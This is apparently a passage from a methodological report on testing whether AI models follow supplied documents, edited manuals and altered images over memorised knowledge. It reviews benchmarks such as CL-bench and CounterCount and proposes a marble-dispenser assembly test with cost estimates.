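The no-document results help to separate several possible causes of the 50 original answers. If the model also gave the original answer without the document, it was probably answering from memory. If it didn't, the old value may still appear somewhere in the edited copy, for example in a table the editor missed. The model may also have treated the edited value as a misprint, which its written explanation might show.

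### Rules that exist only in the supplied text

Testers can also write documents that no model could have memorised. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts prepare 500 texts and 1,899 tasks based on them. The texts were fictional, altered or very obscure, such as the legal system of an invented country. GPT-5.1 did best of ten models, solving 23.7% of the tasks. Without the texts, it solved 0.9% of a sample of 1,000 tasks, so having the document raised its score by about 23 percentage points.

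A task counts as solved only if the response meets all of its yes-or-no criteria, which average 16.6 per task. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently, would solve only about 25% of tasks, so GPT-5.1's low score doesn't mean that it ignored the text in three-quarters of them. Dou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 had ignored relevant parts of the text in 55% of its failures, misapplied it in 62% and broken formatting instructions in 35%, with many failures involving more than one of these.

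In one task, the model was given documentation for a fictional drone delivery system, and the user demanded a function that would bypass the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused, because the documentation had no such function. But its alternative plan left out the airspace request the documentation required and did not fill in the drone's number or destination. The response met two of the four criteria.

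The newer scores available are only slightly higher. In *Learning to Learn from Context*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report 27.0% for Kimi-K3 and 27.6% for Hy4-preview, though they tested no GPT-6 or Claude model. They also judged that 55% of the 500 texts were public documents. This makes the no-document check more important, since a public text could be in a model's training data.

Wu and colleagues wanted training questions that a model could answer only from a document, so they rewrote public documents by changing names and numbers, renumbering sections and shuffling lists. A model then answered each question with and without the rewritten text. They kept a question if the model's answer met at least 60% of the grading criteria with the text and at most 30% without it, with a gap of at least 40 points. About a third of the questions failed because the model could partly answer them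 without the text or did badly even with it.

One pair of examples illustrates why the rewriting mattered. Without any document, the model met all the content criteria for a question about a published internet standard, but only 17% for a question about a rewritten standard. The two questions were different, so the gap can't be attributed to the rewriting alone.

### When the document contradicts memory

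A model can be less likely to follow an edit when its own earlier answer is already in the conversation. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026), an independent researcher, gave five models a sentence that contradicted a fact, such as who directed a film, and then asked about it. GPT-5.5 followed the sentence 98.4% of the time, but 84.0% of the time when its earlier answer was in the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 99.1% to 85.1%. The three conditions should therefore run in separate sessions, or the no-document answer will make the model less likely to follow the edit.

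The wording of the request matters even more. The models almost always followed the sentence when told to rely only on the document. When told to use their own knowledge, they followed the sentence 6% to 71% of the time, depending on the model.

Older studies disagreed about how often models follow a passage that contradicts their training, and the quality of the altered passages may explain why. Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped names in existing passages, and models still gave the answer they had learned in training about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluently written passages, and models followed them about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata argues that a swapped name leaves other details that still fit the original name, so the passage looks wrong. The two studies also used different models, which could explain part of the difference.

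Plausibility can matter for newer models too. In *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025; later updated with GPT-5.2 results), models had to answer from a passage alone. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the passage made an implausible claim than when it agreed with what the model had learned in training. Sun and colleagues also describe a study by Kortukov and colleagues (2024) that used real documents. Models updated their answers more reliably than tests with artificial documents had suggested, but they were more likely to keep the old answer if it appeared anywhere in the text. An editor who changes "three seconds" to "seven" in a test document therefore has to change it everywhere it appears.

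Like the models they mark, model judges can rely on what they already know instead of the text they are given. When GPT-4o judged whether answers matched a reference answer, its agreement with people (Cohen's kappa) was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between people. In one case, the passage recommended motor oil for toothache. The tested model repeated this, as the task required, but GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous. Using a program to compare replies with the two registered answers avoids most of this risk.

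### Edited pictures

Models that follow an edited sentence may still overlook an edit in a picture. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, made 554 pairs of images in which the edited version has an unusual number of parts, such as a rabbit with four ears. The table gives the average for 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on multiple-choice questions, with the human scores below:

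| | Original image right | Edited image right | Usual number given for edited image | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 91.6% | 49.5% | 39.1% | 11.4% |
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% | – | – |

Scores on the original images alone would have been misleading. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on them, at 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the edited images, where the open model Gemma-4-31B scored 64.6%. These models ran with reasoning switched off. Switching it on for four open models raised their scores on the edited images by only 3.8 points on average.

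Models wrongly gave the usual number 64% to 67% of the time when the edit removed a part, compared with 22% to 36% when it added one. A test should therefore include some drawings edited to leave out a screw or washer that such products normally have.

Individual models can do much worse than these averages. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the small model Qwen-3B counted correctly in 138 of 197 ordinary images but in only 6 of the edited ones. For 131 of those 138, it gave the same answer after the edit. Models can miscount even when their visual encoder has captured the information they need. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), models counted the legs of altered animals correctly 2% of the time, but a simple classifier recovered the right number from the visual encoder's output 95% of the time.

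### Fictional devices and partial manuals

Several projects have built devices or manuals that didn't exist before the test. *CheckManual* (2025) studied 110 real appliance manuals from several regions and then created new ones. The real manuals explained operations through text, close-ups of a part, drawings of successive stages, or arrows showing how a part moves. *SynthDCB* (2026) generates simulated devices, such as televisions and car power systems, which an agent queries and controls through tools. A device in a given state always responds to a given command in the same way, so a program can check the outcome.

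Feedback from a device can substitute for its manual. In *Robot Operation of Home Appliances by Reading User Manuals* (2025), a model receives the manual and a photograph of the control panel, proposes one action and may then see what the display shows. With enough attempts, the model could find the right button by trial and error, without using the manual. A fair comparison would therefore give the model the same number of attempts with and without the manual.

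*DiG-bench* (2026) tests that kind of discovery by having people and agents play new games without knowing the rules. In some runs, Gemini agents received the true rules. Comparing those runs with the ordinary ones shows the effect of a perfect rulebook.

Testers can also remove parts of a document to see which ones help. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) did this with a grammar book. Most or all of the improvement in translation came from the book's example sentences, and the grammatical explanations added no clear benefit. *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation* (2025) applied the same idea to invented languages, with grammar books written for the test.

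For software, *NovelAPIBench* (2026) found that selected parts of the documentation worked almost as well as all of it, and recommends runnable examples with precise specifications. It also counted how often models wrote the function themselves instead of using the documented one. Such a program might still work, so a test that checked only its output could wrongly count it as use of the documentation.

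### A physical test with a new device

The same design could work for physical assembly. Nobody appears to have run the following test, and the device is only an illustration.

The device is a tabletop marble dispenser, with a wooden frame, a slow battery motor, two gears and a wheel with one notch. The wheel releases one marble per turn. The motor turns six times a minute. If the motor carries the 20-tooth gear and the wheel the 40-tooth gear, the wheel turns

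6 × 20 / 40 = 3 times a minute

and releases a marble every 20 seconds. If the builder swaps the gears, they still mesh, but the wheel turns 12 times a minute and releases a marble every 5 seconds. One manual shows the slow version and the edited manual shows the fast one. Timing ten marbles then reveals which arrangement the builder made.

A builder who ignored the manual would choose the same gear order as the edited manual about half the time, so a following rate of 50% would not show that the builder had used it. The device needs more choices like this. A chute could lead to the left or right tray, and the lamp could signal each marble or an empty hopper. With three independent two-way choices, a guesser would match the manual on all three in one case in eight.

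Everyone gets the same parts and the same goal, to build something that releases marbles one at a time. The goal doesn't mention speed, because a builder could work out the gear order from that. The manual comes in five versions:

| Version | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|
| No manual | What the parts and general knowledge reveal |
| Words only | Whether builders can turn text into actions |
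| Drawings only | Whether builders can match pictures to real parts |
| Words and drawings | The effect of the full manual |
| Words and drawings, edited | The following rate |

Testers would also record milestones: the right parts selected, the frame standing, the wheel turning, one marble released, and ten released one at a time. If a builder never finishes the frame, testers can't tell whether the builder could have assembled the gears. After a fixed time, they could hand over a finished frame and record that they did, much as Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend for laboratory procedures. The final check is whether the machine works. The person doing the timing shouldn't know which manual the builder had.

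Comparing people with models requires more care because a model can't physically build the dispenser. A robot could build it, but a failure might then be due to the robot's grip. Instead, a helper could follow the model's written instructions literally and send photographs when asked. The helper would have to avoid quietly correcting mistakes, which someone could check on video. One group of people should instruct a helper in the same way, and another should build the dispenser themselves. The difference between these two groups' results would show how much working through a helper lowers performance.

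People and models should get the same legible pages, time limits and internet access. The model also needs well-chosen prompts and tools.

Unlike models, which can start afresh each time, people can't forget a manual they have read, so each person should build a given device only once. With three different devices, each person could build one with no manual, one with the correct manual and one with the edited manual, in random order. That would allow a paired comparison like the one with 200 items, although practice on the first device might help with the later ones.

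### What the tests would cost

Generating edits costs little, but writing good documents takes many hours of expert work. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (2025) reports a cost of $77.83 for generating 29,000 false answers with supporting text, about a quarter of a cent each. Experts needed an average of 20 hours to prepare each CL-bench text with its tasks, or 10,000 hours for all 500.

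Running the models also costs little. The main part of Jeripity Venkata's study used 8,970 calls and cost about $95, roughly a cent per call, but its documents were single sentences. A 20-page manual supplied as A4 images would need about 43,000 tokens. At GPT-5's price per token in Alimin and Schweidtmann's test with the full graph, each question would cost about 7 cents, and the example's 400 questions with a document would cost about $30. Checking the edits would probably cost more, because 200 edits at 15 minutes each would take a person 50 hours.

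The physical test needs more people. By the same approximation as for the laboratory trial, detecting an increase in success from 30% to 60% takes about 31 people per group. Five versions would need 155 people and, at two hours each, 310 hours for one arrangement. This total is still small compared with the Active Site trial, where a single participant could spend 156 hours in the laboratory.

### Are edited manuals too unnatural?

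Real manuals rarely contain deliberate errors, so a model that keeps its original answer when the manual contradicts it may be showing good judgement. A following rate of 100% would be undesirable if, for example, a manual said to connect a lamp to the mains with bare wires. *When Context Misleads* (2026) tests the opposite skill, which is ignoring context that doesn't apply. Its examples follow an invented rule, but the question asks for an answer under the real rule, so a model that applies the invented rule is wrong.

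GPT-5.2's drop on implausible passages gives the objection some force, but manuals do change, and a model's memory can be out of date. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 older models on 270 real changes to software libraries, all from after December 2023. With a short note about the change, about 75% of the programs adopted it at least partly, and 43% of those ran. With full documentation, 66% ran. Some of the programs that didn't adopt the change used the old function instead, so part of the problem also appears with natural edits.

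Human scores also help answer the objection that the edited images were simply confusing, since Alzahrani and colleagues found that people scored 97.5% on them. Telling the models that some images were altered and that they should count only what they saw raised their average by 4.3 points, to 53.8%, so surprise at the edits can't explain most of the failures. The images were still stranger than a typical revision to a manual, so the gap may be a different size for manuals.

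Using a new device largely avoids the problem. The marble dispenser has no original version that a model could have seen in training, and each manual correctly describes a machine that works. For existing products, testers can limit edits to changes a manufacturer might plausibly make, such as a longer reset time, and have people rate how plausible each version is without knowing which is real. They can also let the model report a suspected error alongside its answer, and count those reports separately. A model that writes "the manual says seven seconds, but three is usual for this pump" has read the page, even if it then recommends three.
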